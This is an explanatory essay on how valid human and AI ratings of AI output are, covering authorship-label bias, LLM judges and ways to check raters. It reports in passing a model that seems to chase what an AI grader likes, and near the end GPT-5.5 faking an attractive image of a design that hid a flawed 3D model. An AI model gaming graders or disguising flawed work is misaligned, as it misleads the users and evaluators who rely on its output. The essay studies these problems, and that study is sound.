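| How often they chose GPT-4's passage | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Haverals and Martin measure the bias as the difference between the last two columns, which is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the models. They also report it as Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the gap between two proportions:

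h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

This comes to 0.28 for people and 0.70 for the models. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The bias measured in human raters may partly reflect Queneau's fame, because the label on his passages named him and his translator, while the other label said that GPT-4 had generated the text. The researchers later found about the same bias with plainer labels ("Human-authored" and "AI-authored"), but they tested these only on AI models.

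Labels seemed to matter less when readers could check the answer. On the exercise that bans the letter *e*, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's faulty version under its true label, and only 6 of 33 did when it carried the human label. With so few people, the drop could be chance, but there is no sign that they excused the mistakes because they thought a human had made them. The models, however, chose the faulty version more often under the human label, in 23 of 36 runs compared with 11 of 38 under the true one. In another exercise, which cuts off the ends of words, how much to cut is a matter of opinion, and the human label raised the share of people choosing GPT-4's version by 22 points.

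In *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg (2026) gave participants short stories written by either a human or ChatGPT. They told half of the participants that a human had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who the real author was. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), readers rated the AI stories 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement, while believing that a human wrote the story raised ratings by 3 percent. The preference for ChatGPT's text was therefore larger than the preference for a human label.

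The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine. It is knowing that ruins it* quotes the researchers' conclusion that people "prefer AI-generated stories while believing that these stories are worse". In two further experiments, 39.4 and 52 percent of people correctly picked the human story from a pair. The same stories appeared under both labels, so the choice of stories influences the label's effect less than it influences the preference for AI.

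Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Robert Seamans ran the largest set of experiments. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports that their 16 experiments, with 27,491 people, kept each text the same and changed only what readers believed about its author. Readers rated the text lower when they thought AI had written it. The researchers tried changing the narrator's perspective, using aliens and robots as characters, and telling people how capable AI is, but nothing reliably removed the penalty.

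### Bias or a proper response

A reader who lowers a story's score on learning that AI wrote it may be prejudiced, may be using the label as evidence about something hard to check, or may think the story's origin is part of what they are judging. The score looks the same in each case, so we can't call the change a bias until we know what the rating was supposed to measure.

If a rating is supposed to measure readability, a label saying who wrote the passage should make no difference, because the sentences are just as easy to follow either way. The same is true of how well a passage matches a style, which Haverals and Martin asked participants to judge. The participants knew the style and could see both passages. The labels could still have been useful evidence if GPT-4's passages were usually the worse match, but people who saw no labels slightly preferred GPT-4's passages. The labels' effect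 on people's choices in that experiment therefore looks like bias.

One of Raj and colleagues' experiments supports a similar conclusion. They asked some of its 3,590 participants to judge a text as art and others to judge it on qualities such as coherence and logic. Dolan reports that the penalty for AI was no smaller in the second group. It should have been smaller if readers were only withholding credit for human effort or feeling, since neither makes a text more logical. Readers seem to have also marked AI down on qualities that don't depend on who wrote the text, much as crowdworkers saw factual errors that weren't there when an answer was irrelevant.

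If a rating is meant to measure achievement, raters need to know who made the work and how. A blind rating can show that a poem is moving, but not whether it was hard to write. Raters should therefore judge the metre of an AI's sonnet by the same standard as any other sonnet's, though its merit as an achievement may be quite different.

A label that says only "AI" gives too little information to judge achievement. Raj and colleagues found that readers judged a story just as harshly when told that a person had written it using AI as a tool. That person might have typed one sentence or spent months rewriting, and a careful judge would want to know which.

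Sincerity can depend on the author too. If a reader is moved by a poem about a child's death, believing that the child's mother wrote it, and then learns that a model did, the reader can no longer take it as testimony, though the words are the same. In Raj and colleagues' experiments, a loss of perceived authenticity was the strongest explanation for the lower ratings. That would be a good reason to lower a memoir's score, but a weaker one for a short story, because human fiction writers also invent grieving parents.

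Enjoyment is different because the rating measures the reader's own response. If people enjoy a story less once they know that AI wrote it, a lower score is accurate, even if their reason is a prejudice. Researchers still have to choose which readers to ask. A publisher that will put "written by AI" on the cover should get ratings from people who have seen that label, since blind ratings would probably be too high.

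People may report less enjoyment of AI works than they feel. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had GPT-4 write a story in the style of Jason Brown. They told half of their 654 participants that AI had written it and the other half that Brown had. After reading the first part, people who thought it was by AI rated it lower, but they were willing to give up as much money and do as much work to read the ending as those who thought it was by Brown. They may have enjoyed the story just as much and rated it lower on principle, or they may have liked it less and still wanted to know what happened.

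## Would AI systems be more valid judges?

Human raters run out of time, get tired and skip what bores them. An AI judge can read a long report in seconds, open every file a program depends on, and read the thousandth output as thoroughly as the first. Researchers can also test an AI judge in ways that don't work with people. They can show it two outputs, then the same two in reverse order with no memory of the first round, and average the answers.

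But a thorough judge can still be wrong, and AI judges have biases too. For example, in the test with Queneau's style exercises, authorship labels swayed AI models more than they swayed people. AI judges are usually tested by how well they agree with human ratings, but if those ratings are in doubt, this test can't show whether the AI or the human raters judge better.

### What agreement can show

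Suppose people pick the better of two answers 70 percent of the time and an AI judge does so 90 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 63 percent of pairs and both are wrong on 3 percent, so they agree on 66 percent. A judge that copied every human choice would agree with people on every pair but be right on only 70 percent, while a judge that was always right would agree with people on only 70 percent. The usual test, which measures agreement with people, would therefore rank the copy above the perfect judge.

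More generally, if people are right with probability h and the judge with probability a, then

P(agree) = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a) + 2c

Here c is a covariance that measures how far people and the judge are right and wrong on the same pairs. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 0.21 for the copy. High agreement can mean that both are accurate, or that c is large because they share errors. Shared errors are plausible because developers train many models on human ratings. A model that has learned to score confident answers higher will agree with raters who do the same.

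Low agreement is just as ambiguous. If people were right 90 percent of the time and the AI judge 70 percent, they would also agree on 66 percent of pairs.

Sometimes humans and AI systems judge differently and neither is clearly wrong. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026), researchers and a language model each chose papers from the same set of 280 for a review of research on food systems, and their selections overlapped by only 20 percent. The same model wrote a review from each selection, using the same prompt, but the model's selection led to a mainstream, politically neutral review and the researchers' to a critical one. The researchers regard the model's tendency to choose mainstream work as a bias, but a reader who wanted an overview of mainstream research might prefer its selection.

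These problems arise when ratings are evidence of something else. But if a film studio wants to know which ending audiences will enjoy, an AI judge is valid to the extent that it predicts the audience's ratings. Agreement with human raters is the right test here, provided the raters resemble the audience.

### Twenty datasets

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human raters on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items. In most cases the models received the same instructions as the human raters. GPT-4o did best overall, with an average kappa of 0.28 for categorical ratings and an average rank correlation of 0.50 for graded ones.

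These averages hide large differences between tasks. The table compares how well GPT-4o and a single person each agree with the same human panel. The figures for factual consistency and chatbot safety are kappas, and the others are rank correlations.

| What the raters judged | GPT-4o and the panel | One person and the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Generated recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | 0.72 | 0.74 |
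| News summaries | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| English–German translation (2020) | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Replies in casual conversation | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o predicted the panel's view of recipes better than a typical panel member did, but this doesn't show that the recipes work in a kitchen. On safety, GPT-4o agreed with the panel less than expected by chance. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' safety training, which makes some of them refuse to judge such material.

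On graded scores, all the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features while experts apply stricter criteria, but they call this speculative. If they are right, an AI judge validated against crowdworkers' ratings may have learned their mistakes.

The models also agreed with people more about human writing than about machine writing. A developer who validates an AI judge on human essays therefore can't assume that it will do as well on AI essays. The researchers took this as a sign that models favour machine-generated text, but lower agreement doesn't show whether the models rated that text higher or lower than people did. The tasks also differed, since raters mostly judged human text for properties such as grammar or toxicity, and machine text for the quality of a translation, summary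 or plan.

All 11 models are now old, and later models may agree with people more. Even if they do, the main difficulty remains. Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge that people and models may agree because they have similar biases, so the human ratings may need validating as well.

### Seven judges, seven sets of scores

AI judges can also be very different instruments. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave seven models from different companies the same definitions and scales and had them score executives' answers in 1,946 earnings calls. The rank correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.52. It was 0.85 for how positive the executives sounded, but only 0.32 for the company's integrity.

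Only 34 percent of the variation in scores came from the models agreeing that some calls should score higher than others. Another 33 percent came from some models giving higher scores overall, and 32 percent came from models differing in how they scored particular calls relative to other calls.

Vague definitions don't fully explain the disagreement. The most precisely defined task had the lowest correlation, at 0.23. In it, the models had to count specific words, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the total number of words. Language models are known to be weak at counting, so the low correlation may reflect that weakness more than their judgement.

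Averaging the seven models' scores produced a reliable ranking of calls for ten of the 13 measures, but reliable score levels for only five. Boustanifar and Mansouri used cheap models from late 2025 and report that newer ones disagree less, though still substantially. They also point out that agreement between models is necessary for validity but not sufficient. The seven models agreed closely about how positive the executives sounded, yet their combined score correlated at only about 0.3 with an established word-counting measure of the same thing, and either measure could be the worse one.

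### Do AI judges prefer AI work?

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score outputs like its own more highly than their quality warrants. A judge that prefers its own work isn't necessarily biased, because the work may be better. To show a bias, researchers need some other measure of quality.

Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, studied 4,813 answers in Italian to a standard creativity task, which asks for unusual uses of a shoe and a fork. ChatGPT-4o gave 3,548 of the answers and 81 psychology students gave the rest. Two trained raters who didn't know the source of the answers scored their originality from 1 to 5. Three automatic judges then scored the same answers: ChatGPT-4o itself and two systems trained on human creativity ratings, OCSAI and CLAUS.

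The researchers split the students into a more creative half and a less creative half based on each judge's scores. They then cut every answer down to its core idea and had the automatic judges rescore the shortened answers.

| Judge and version scored | ChatGPT-4o's ideas | More creative students | Less creative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, full answers | 1.99 | 2.11 | 1.96 |
| OCSAI, full answers | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.62 |
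| CLAUS, full answers | 3.31 | 3.09 | 2.96 |
| ChatGPT-4o, full answers | 3.49 | 3.07 | 2.37 |
| OCSAI, core ideas | 2.77 | 2.80 | 2.46 |
| CLAUS, core ideas | 3.02 | 3.10 | 2.95 |
| ChatGPT-4o, core ideas | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.04 |

With full answers, all three automatic judges ranked ChatGPT-4o's ideas first, while people ranked the more creative students first. With core ideas, every judge ranked the more creative students first, though OCSAI did so only marginally. ChatGPT-4o's average score for its own ideas was 1.43 points lower with core ideas than with full answers. The judges seem to have rewarded detail rather than authorship. CLAUS is built on a different language model, so it wasn't literally favoring its own work when it ranked ChatGPT-4o's full answers first.

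The reversal is only partial. Students counted as more or less creative according to each judge's own scores, which favours the more creative half. OCSAI scored ChatGPT-4o's core ideas about level with those of the more creative half and far above those of the less creative half, so it still scored them higher than the students' ideas as a whole.

The human raters never scored the core ideas alone, so we don't know how much the detail influenced their scores. They also gave 94 percent of all answers a 2, so their scores can do little to distinguish good ideas from ordinary ones. Cutting an answer can also remove some of what made it original, such as the toothpick rake in a proposal to use a shoe as a miniature garden.

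Epoch AI's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work suggests that the problem extends beyond creativity tests. It gets worse if developers use an AI judge's scores in training, because the model will learn whatever the judge overrates. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, that the model seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will like, which might not match what the user wants. This is one user's impression, but it describes the AI equivalent of training a model on the ratings of hurried humans.

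### AI judges and 151 people

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compares what models report about themselves on a questionnaire with how AI judges and people each rate their behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 2,500 answers to everyday requests, and none judged models from its own company. A group of 151 people gave 906 ratings of 300 of those answers.

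The two groups' average ratings of the 25 models had a mean correlation of 0.51. The correlation was highest for how guarded a model was (0.63) and lowest for how deferential it was (0.25). Noise in the human ratings probably explains part of the gap, since random error lowers any correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one set × reliability of the other)

The human ratings of wordiness had a reliability of 0.31. Even a perfect judge could therefore have correlated with them at only about √0.31 = 0.56, and the AI judges reached 0.53. The AI judges may have agreed with people about as much as the reliability of the human ratings allowed.

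The AI judges' wordiness scores also correlated more strongly with word count (0.87) than people's scores did (0.44). The study treats this as a sign of the AI judges' known bias towards surface features. But the same correction for noise raises the human correlation to about 0.79, so people may have relied on length nearly as much.

The result for responsiveness, or how well a model adapts to and engages with a request, is harder to explain by noise. The models' own reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, even though people and AI judges agreed fairly well (0.59). Adjusting for length and formatting didn't remove the link between the models' reports and the AI judges' ratings. The AI judges and the models they rate may have a similar idea of what a good assistant is like, one that people don't fully share. If so, comparing AI judges with each other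 wouldn't reveal this bias, because they would all have it.

This evidence is tentative. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it was one of several comparisons, and the p-value was not corrected for that. With only 25 models, one shared quality could still explain all three sets of scores.

### A good score with a poor explanation

Audio description is narration that tells blind and low-vision viewers what is happening on screen. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (Do, Barajas and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 descriptions of ten short videos, with one by a volunteer and two by AI systems for each video. Three accessibility experts, who didn't know which were which, agreed on ratings for six qualities, including the timing of the narration. Another 25 people (four with accessibility experience, the rest novices) and 19 AI models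 then rated the same descriptions.

To compare the raters, the researchers used item response theory, which examiners developed for school tests. In its simplest form, the chance that a rater matches the experts on an item is

P(match) = σ(θ − b)

where θ is the rater's proficiency, b is the difficulty of the item and σ is the logistic function. If θ = 1, the rater will match the experts about 73 percent of the time on an item of difficulty 0 but only 27 percent of the time on one of difficulty 2. A plain percentage of matches would treat the two items alike.

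The best AI models came about as close to the experts' ratings as the human raters did, but the models' reasons were less reliable and less useful for improving a description. This matters because a volunteer who gets a 2 for timing needs to know which sentence to move. The models' reasons were sometimes unreliable in the earnings calls too, where models cited the same passage in support of opposite verdicts.

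Choosing the best of 19 models after seeing the results makes AI judges look somewhat better than choosing one in advance would. The method also treats the experts as correct by definition, so a rater who noticed a fault the experts had missed would score lower for it. Do and colleagues acknowledge that their six qualities still need validating with blind and low-vision users, the people the descriptions are for.

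### Which research proposal is better?

A research proposal can't be checked against a known answer, at least until someone carries it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Each researcher scored the proposals alone, discussed them with a partner and then revised the scores.

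Before these discussions, researchers' preferences matched only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They used that researcher's preference as the correct answer, or label, for each of the 92 remaining pairs.

To estimate human accuracy, they took scores for the same proposals from researchers who hadn't discussed them with the labeller. These scores pointed to the same winner 77 percent of the time, and 83 percent of the time on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals. The 19 AI models ranged from 41 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60 percent for Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.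 With so few pairs, random guessing would usually give a score between 40 and 60 percent.

There are good reasons to question the labels. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92. The filters selected pairs on which people were likely to agree, so the 77 percent doesn't describe how well researchers judge proposals in general. Unlike the models, the researchers had discussed their choices. In the main test, the models had to predict how a particular researcher had scored each proposal. When Baig and colleagues asked the models for their own judgement instead, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51 to 62 percent, while Fable 5 stayed at 60.

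Still, random errors in the labels can't explain results this low. If two researchers are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes, 77 percent agreement implies that each is right about 87 percent of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). A perfect judge would then match about 87 percent of the labels, and Fable 5 would be right on only about 64 percent of pairs. The models could be much better than this only if the researchers tended to make the same mistakes, which is possible because they all came from two organisations in a small field.

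The existing data allow only a weak test of this idea. Other researchers mostly agreed with the label on 63 pairs and mostly disagreed with it on 16. If the models recognised good proposals that the labeller had missed, they should often have disagreed with the label on those 16. Fable 5 matched the label on 64 percent of the 63 pairs and 56 percent of the 16, and Kimi K3 matched it on 57 percent of the 63 and 56 percent of the 16. The models don't seem to have sided with the dissenting researchers, but 56 percent of 16 is only nine pairs. This test also can't detect a mistake that all the researchers made.

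Some of the models' faults don't depend on the labels. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs that shared a question, hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on average.

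The most direct way to find out whether models or researchers are right would be to take pairs of projects on which they disagree, randomly assign the projects to comparable teams, and compare the results. This would settle only some disputes. When Baig and colleagues analysed the researchers' discussions, they traced 23 percent of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which experiments could resolve. Another 21 percent came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which no experiment can resolve. A further 17 percent came from one researcher misreading the proposal, which a second reading might resolve.

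A test requiring fewer resources, like the one that could separate experts' taste in fiction from lay readers', would have new researchers read the arguments for each side without knowing which came from a model. A persuasive argument can be wrong, so the test would work best for claims the researchers could check, such as whether someone had already done the proposed experiment.

Other researchers have looked for standards outside a panel's opinion. *TastyBench* has models predict how fast papers will gather citations, though its creators suspect that this is a flawed measure of good research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares the proposals that models write with what a research community later publishes. Both standards record what researchers chose to do, so a model that proposed a good idea would score poorly if the field had neglected it.

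An outside standard can be informative even when it measures only part of quality. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) had 73 social scientists and 25 AI models write theories about when academic papers discuss racial or gender inequality. Raters who didn't know the source thought the AI theories were better. The researchers then compared the theories' predictions with patterns in real papers. The AI models predicted about as well as individual scientists, or better, but the extra complexity of their theories wasn't associated with more accurate predictions. If that complexity helped to impress the raters, they were partly rewarding a feature that wasn't associated with accuracy.

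### When the viewer is a machine

For some outputs, the aim is to measure how an AI system responds to them. Engineers who design image compression have traditionally asked people how good the compressed pictures look. JPEG discards fine detail and some colour information because human eyes barely notice the loss. But software now analyses many pictures that no person looks at, such as frames from traffic cameras, and engineers have begun to develop compression for machine vision.

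Suppose a camera can compress pictures of cars in two ways that produce files of the same size. One makes the pictures look smooth but blurs the number plates, while the other fills them with ugly blocks but keeps the edges of the digits sharp. People would probably prefer the smooth pictures. But if the plate-reading software identifies 60 percent of plates from the smooth pictures and 95 percent from the blocky ones, the blocky ones are better for reading plates. The human ratings may accurately record how the pictures look to people, but the engineer needs to know how well the software can read the plates.

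The damage can also be invisible to people. Researchers have long known that they can make an image classifier give the wrong answer by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Ordinary compression is less likely to have this effect, because researchers design those changes to mislead the classifier.

The engineer can avoid ratings by running the software on compressed pictures and counting its mistakes at each file size. The engineer has to check its answers against the true plate numbers, because software that gives the same answer before and after compression may have been wrong both times. The results apply only to the software tested, since another program may depend on details the first ignored. And if a court later asks a witness to identify the driver from the same footage, how the picture looks to a person will matter again.

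## How can one check whether a rating is valid?

The camera engineer could compare two kinds of compression because someone could read the number plates and count the software's mistakes. Ratings are also easiest to check against an answer obtained without ratings. Where no such answer exists, researchers can test whether ratings predict what happens later, plant errors for raters to find, or at least work out why scores differ. Roughly speaking, each check proves less than the one before it.

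### Proofs a computer can check

Ratings can be checked most reliably in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof once someone has rewritten it in the programming language Lean. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this eases a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two.

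A research team could use material like this to test raters by giving mathematicians some manuscripts with complete Lean proofs and some with known errors, allowing an hour for each, and asking how likely the main result is to be correct. The team would need many manuscripts with errors. If 90 out of 100 are correct, a rater who approves everything is right 90 percent of the time without showing any ability to spot mistakes. The three withdrawn manuscripts would together add only one test item, because they all depend on the same wrong sign and a mathematician who noticed it would reject all three.

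The results might not carry over to manuscripts without a Lean proof, because some mathematics is harder to formalise. OpenAI also chose what to publish. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the manuscripts as the results the company judged significant enough to publish.

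A proof checker also can't establish whether a theorem matters. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A proof checker can't establish whether a proof explains anything, either. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. As a journal editor, he said, he would have put it "straight into the bin". The result may still be true. Researchers could check ratings of clarity by testing whether readers can apply a paper's method to a new problem.

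### Do ratings predict what happens next?

Most outputs have no proof, but later events can show how good they were. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, describes an experiment in which people and ChatGPT read transcripts of speed dates and rated romantic attraction. The experimenters knew which couples had exchanged contact details. Ratings by people and by ChatGPT correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but with the outcome at only about 0.12. Both had treated negations as a sign of rejection, whereas in these conversations negations weakly predicted attraction. No comparison between raters could have revealed the mistake, because they all made it. (Some people exchange numbers out of politeness, so the ratings may have tracked attraction slightly better than 0.12 suggests.)

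In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026) studied 4,210 remarks that surgeons made to trainees during operations. GPT-4o scored each remark from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and the researchers tested whether the scores predicted how the trainee responded. Using all six scores, a program predicted changes in behaviour with an AUROC of 0.75. If one remark preceded a change and another didn't, the program would rank the first higher 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

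In the table, a rate ratio above 1 means that trainees responded more often to remarks with higher scores. An asterisk marks a ratio that the researchers couldn't distinguish from 1.

| Quality of the remark | Agreement between two people (kappa) | Rate ratio, trainee changes behaviour | Rate ratio, trainee replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Actionability | 0.76 | 1.22 | 1.07 |
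| Urgency | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.02* |
| Reflection | 0.71 | 0.72 | 1.34 |
| Clarity | 0.67 | 0.97* | 1.13 |
| Timeliness | 0.44 | 1.24 | 0.88 |

Raters agreed least about timeliness, yet it had the strongest positive link with changes in behaviour. A researcher who kept only the most reliable criteria would have discarded it. Clarity had no detectable link with behaviour, but trainees were more likely to reply to clear remarks, so whether the clarity scores look valid depends on the outcome chosen. Reflective remarks look worst if the aim is an immediate change. But surgeons make them to encourage longer-term learning, and a remark would count as a failure here even if the trainee thought about it for a week and then operated better.

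The study shows how to run this check, but it is weaker evidence that human ratings pass it. GPT-4o produced the predictive scores, and people rated only 30 remarks, to see whether they agreed with it. Human surgeons made the remarks, so the study can't show whether ratings of AI feedback would predict anything. The correlation also doesn't prove that good feedback caused the changes. A surgeon probably gives urgent, specific instructions when something is going wrong, and the trainee might have corrected it anyway.

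If researchers run this check on both human and AI work, they may find that the same rating predicts success better for one than for the other. This can happen even if raters treat the two alike, because more of one kind may have been good to begin with. Suppose a rater passes 80 percent of good repair guides and 20 percent of bad ones, whoever wrote them. If half of the human guides are good, then 80 percent of the human guides that pass are good, because 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80. If 90 percent of the AI guides are good, then about 97 percent of the AI guides that pass are good, because 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02) ≈ 0.97.

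### Planting errors in both kinds of work

AI developers could check raters the way examination boards do. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, describe how a board can track each rater's accuracy by including answers whose scores experts have already agreed on. Because the agreed scores are themselves ratings, this shows whether raters follow the experts but not whether the experts are right.

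Planted errors, such as the bugs that McAleese and colleagues used to test AI critics, don't have this weakness. Researchers can plant the same errors in human and AI work to find out whether raters treat the two alike.

Researchers can test whether raters trust a model too much by planting errors in its work and in people's work, but they need to count false alarms as well as the errors raters catch. For example, they could take 50 patient leaflets written by pharmacists and 50 written by a language model, check that all the doses are right, and then change one dose in 25 leaflets from each set, say from 5 milligrams to 50. Suppose raters catch 20 of the 25 errors in the pharmacists' leaflets and 12 of the 25 in the model's. This could be because they trust the model too much. But if they also object to 10 of the pharmacists' 25 correct leaflets and only 2 of the model's, they may just be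 quicker to object to the pharmacists' work.

The kind of error matters too. A misplaced zero is a typical human error, while a model might cite a trial that never took place. Researchers could plant both kinds of error in leaflets written by people and in leaflets written by the model. If raters miss the invented trial in both sets of leaflets, they don't know to look for that kind of error. If they miss both kinds of error more often in the model's leaflets, something about its writing is making them less careful. Fixing one of these problems wouldn't necessarily fix the other.

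### Matching works of equal quality

Researchers can plant errors in a work to test whether raters notice particular faults. To test whether a rating of 7 stands for the same quality in human and AI work, they have to measure quality without the raters, match human and AI works on that measure, and compare their ratings. Computer programs are convenient for this because a large set of hidden tests can show how much of a program works.

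A small version might go like this:

1. Collect programs that people and an AI system wrote from the same instructions, and run the hidden tests on all of them.
2. Choose 80 programs, ten from each source at each of four levels: about 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of tests passed.
3. Recruit ten programmers and give each of them 24 programs in random order, three from each source at each level. Every program then gets three ratings.
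4. Hide the source, but leave the style of the code alone, because style may be what misleads the raters.
5. Ask how much of the required behaviour the program gets right, on a scale from 0 to 10, and compare the averages at each level.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Tests passed | Average score, human programs | Average score, AI programs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.1 | 5.2 |
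| 50% | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| 75% | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 8.8 | 8.7 |

These raters judge perfect programs from both sources about equally but overrate bad AI programs by two points. In the earlier equation, the AI programs have a higher intercept and a flatter slope. An overall average could hide this difference. If nearly all the AI programs in a study were excellent, the raters would seem to treat the two sources equally.

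A study this small can detect only large gaps. Suppose equally good programs differ in how much they impress raters, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and single ratings add noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. Each average then has a standard error of √(1/10 + 1.5²/30) ≈ 0.42, and the gap between two averages has a standard error of about 0.59. The two-point gap is more than three times that size, but a half-point gap would be smaller than the standard error, so the study could not reliably detect it.

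The question to raters has to match the measure of quality. If the raters had scored the programs for overall quality, the AI programs might have deserved extra points for clearer code. The measure also has to be precise. Suppose quality were measured by how many of ten volunteers could follow a repair guide, and AI guides were usually better than human-written ones. An AI guide that only five volunteers could follow would often be a good guide that scored low by chance, while a human-written guide with the same result would more often be mediocre. Raters who scored the AI guide higher would then seem biased even though they were right.

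Pita describes a study that compared errors across groups of people in a similar way. Four language models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 categories that trained sociologists had already applied. In ten of the 19 categories, the best model's errors varied with who was speaking. When it coded for low educational ambition, its errors were 48 percent more negative for refugees than for hosts. Such errors were large enough to reverse the apparent relationship between two variables. The raters in this study were models and the standard was human judgement, but researchers could look for the same pattern in people's ratings of human and AI work.

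The main drawback of matching is that it requires an independent measure of quality, and where one exists people hardly need ratings. One can hope that raters who pass this check on programs with hidden tests will also fairly rate programs without them. This is more plausible for similar programs than for other kinds of output, such as business plans.

### Where the differences between scores come from

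When researchers have nothing outside the ratings to compare them with, they can still check how much the scores would change with other raters or tasks. Generalizability theory, developed by the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues, separates the variation in scores by cause.

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied it to an American school examination in Chinese. Thirty students each wrote two stories and two emails, and two experienced human raters scored them all. Four parts of the variation in the email scores affect how students rank against each other:

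| Source of variation in the email scores | Variance |
|---|---|
| Some students write better emails than others | 0.504 |
| Some students do better on one email than on the other | 0.297 |
| Some raters favour particular students | 0.054 |
| Everything else, including noise | 0.088 |

Strict raters and hard tasks add further variation, but they shift every student's score by the same amount and leave the ranking alone. If students write nₜ emails each and nᵣ raters score them all, the reliability of the ranking is

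0.504 / (0.504 + 0.297/nₜ + 0.054/nᵣ + 0.088/(nₜnᵣ))

With one email and one rater, this is about 0.53. The usual measure of agreement between raters gives about 0.85 for the same data ((0.504 + 0.297) / 0.943), because it covers only the particular email being rated and so counts a student's good luck with the topic as part of what it measures. The raters agreed well on who had written the better email, but their ratings were much weaker evidence of who would write the better email next time.

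The formula can also help decide whether to pay for more raters or more emails. A second rater would raise the reliability from 0.53 to 0.58, while a second email would raise it to 0.67. These estimates are rough because the study had only 30 students and two raters, and the proportions will differ for other work. But anyone comparing chatbots can do the same calculation with chatbots in place of students and prompts in place of emails. If one chatbot is better at recipes and another at tax questions, hiring more raters to judge the same recipe won't show which is better overall.

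Like other measures of reliability, this one can't detect a mistake that all raters share, such as giving AI work two extra points for polish. It can reveal a bias that only some raters have, because the raters' scores will then diverge more on AI work than on human work.

### Paid projects

The Remote Labor Index contains 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields ranging from architecture to animation. In mid-2026, human evaluators judged Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as the paid professional's on 16.1 percent of the projects they had scored. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

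The mid-2026 round also offers some evidence that the evaluators notice things that matter. The Decoder reports that AI judges put the models in the right order but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times as high as the evaluators did, and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times as high. The gap alone doesn't show whose scores were right. But on one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a design, while the actual 3D model was flawed. Anyone who opens the model in the right software can find the flaw, so on this project the human standard rests on more than opinion.

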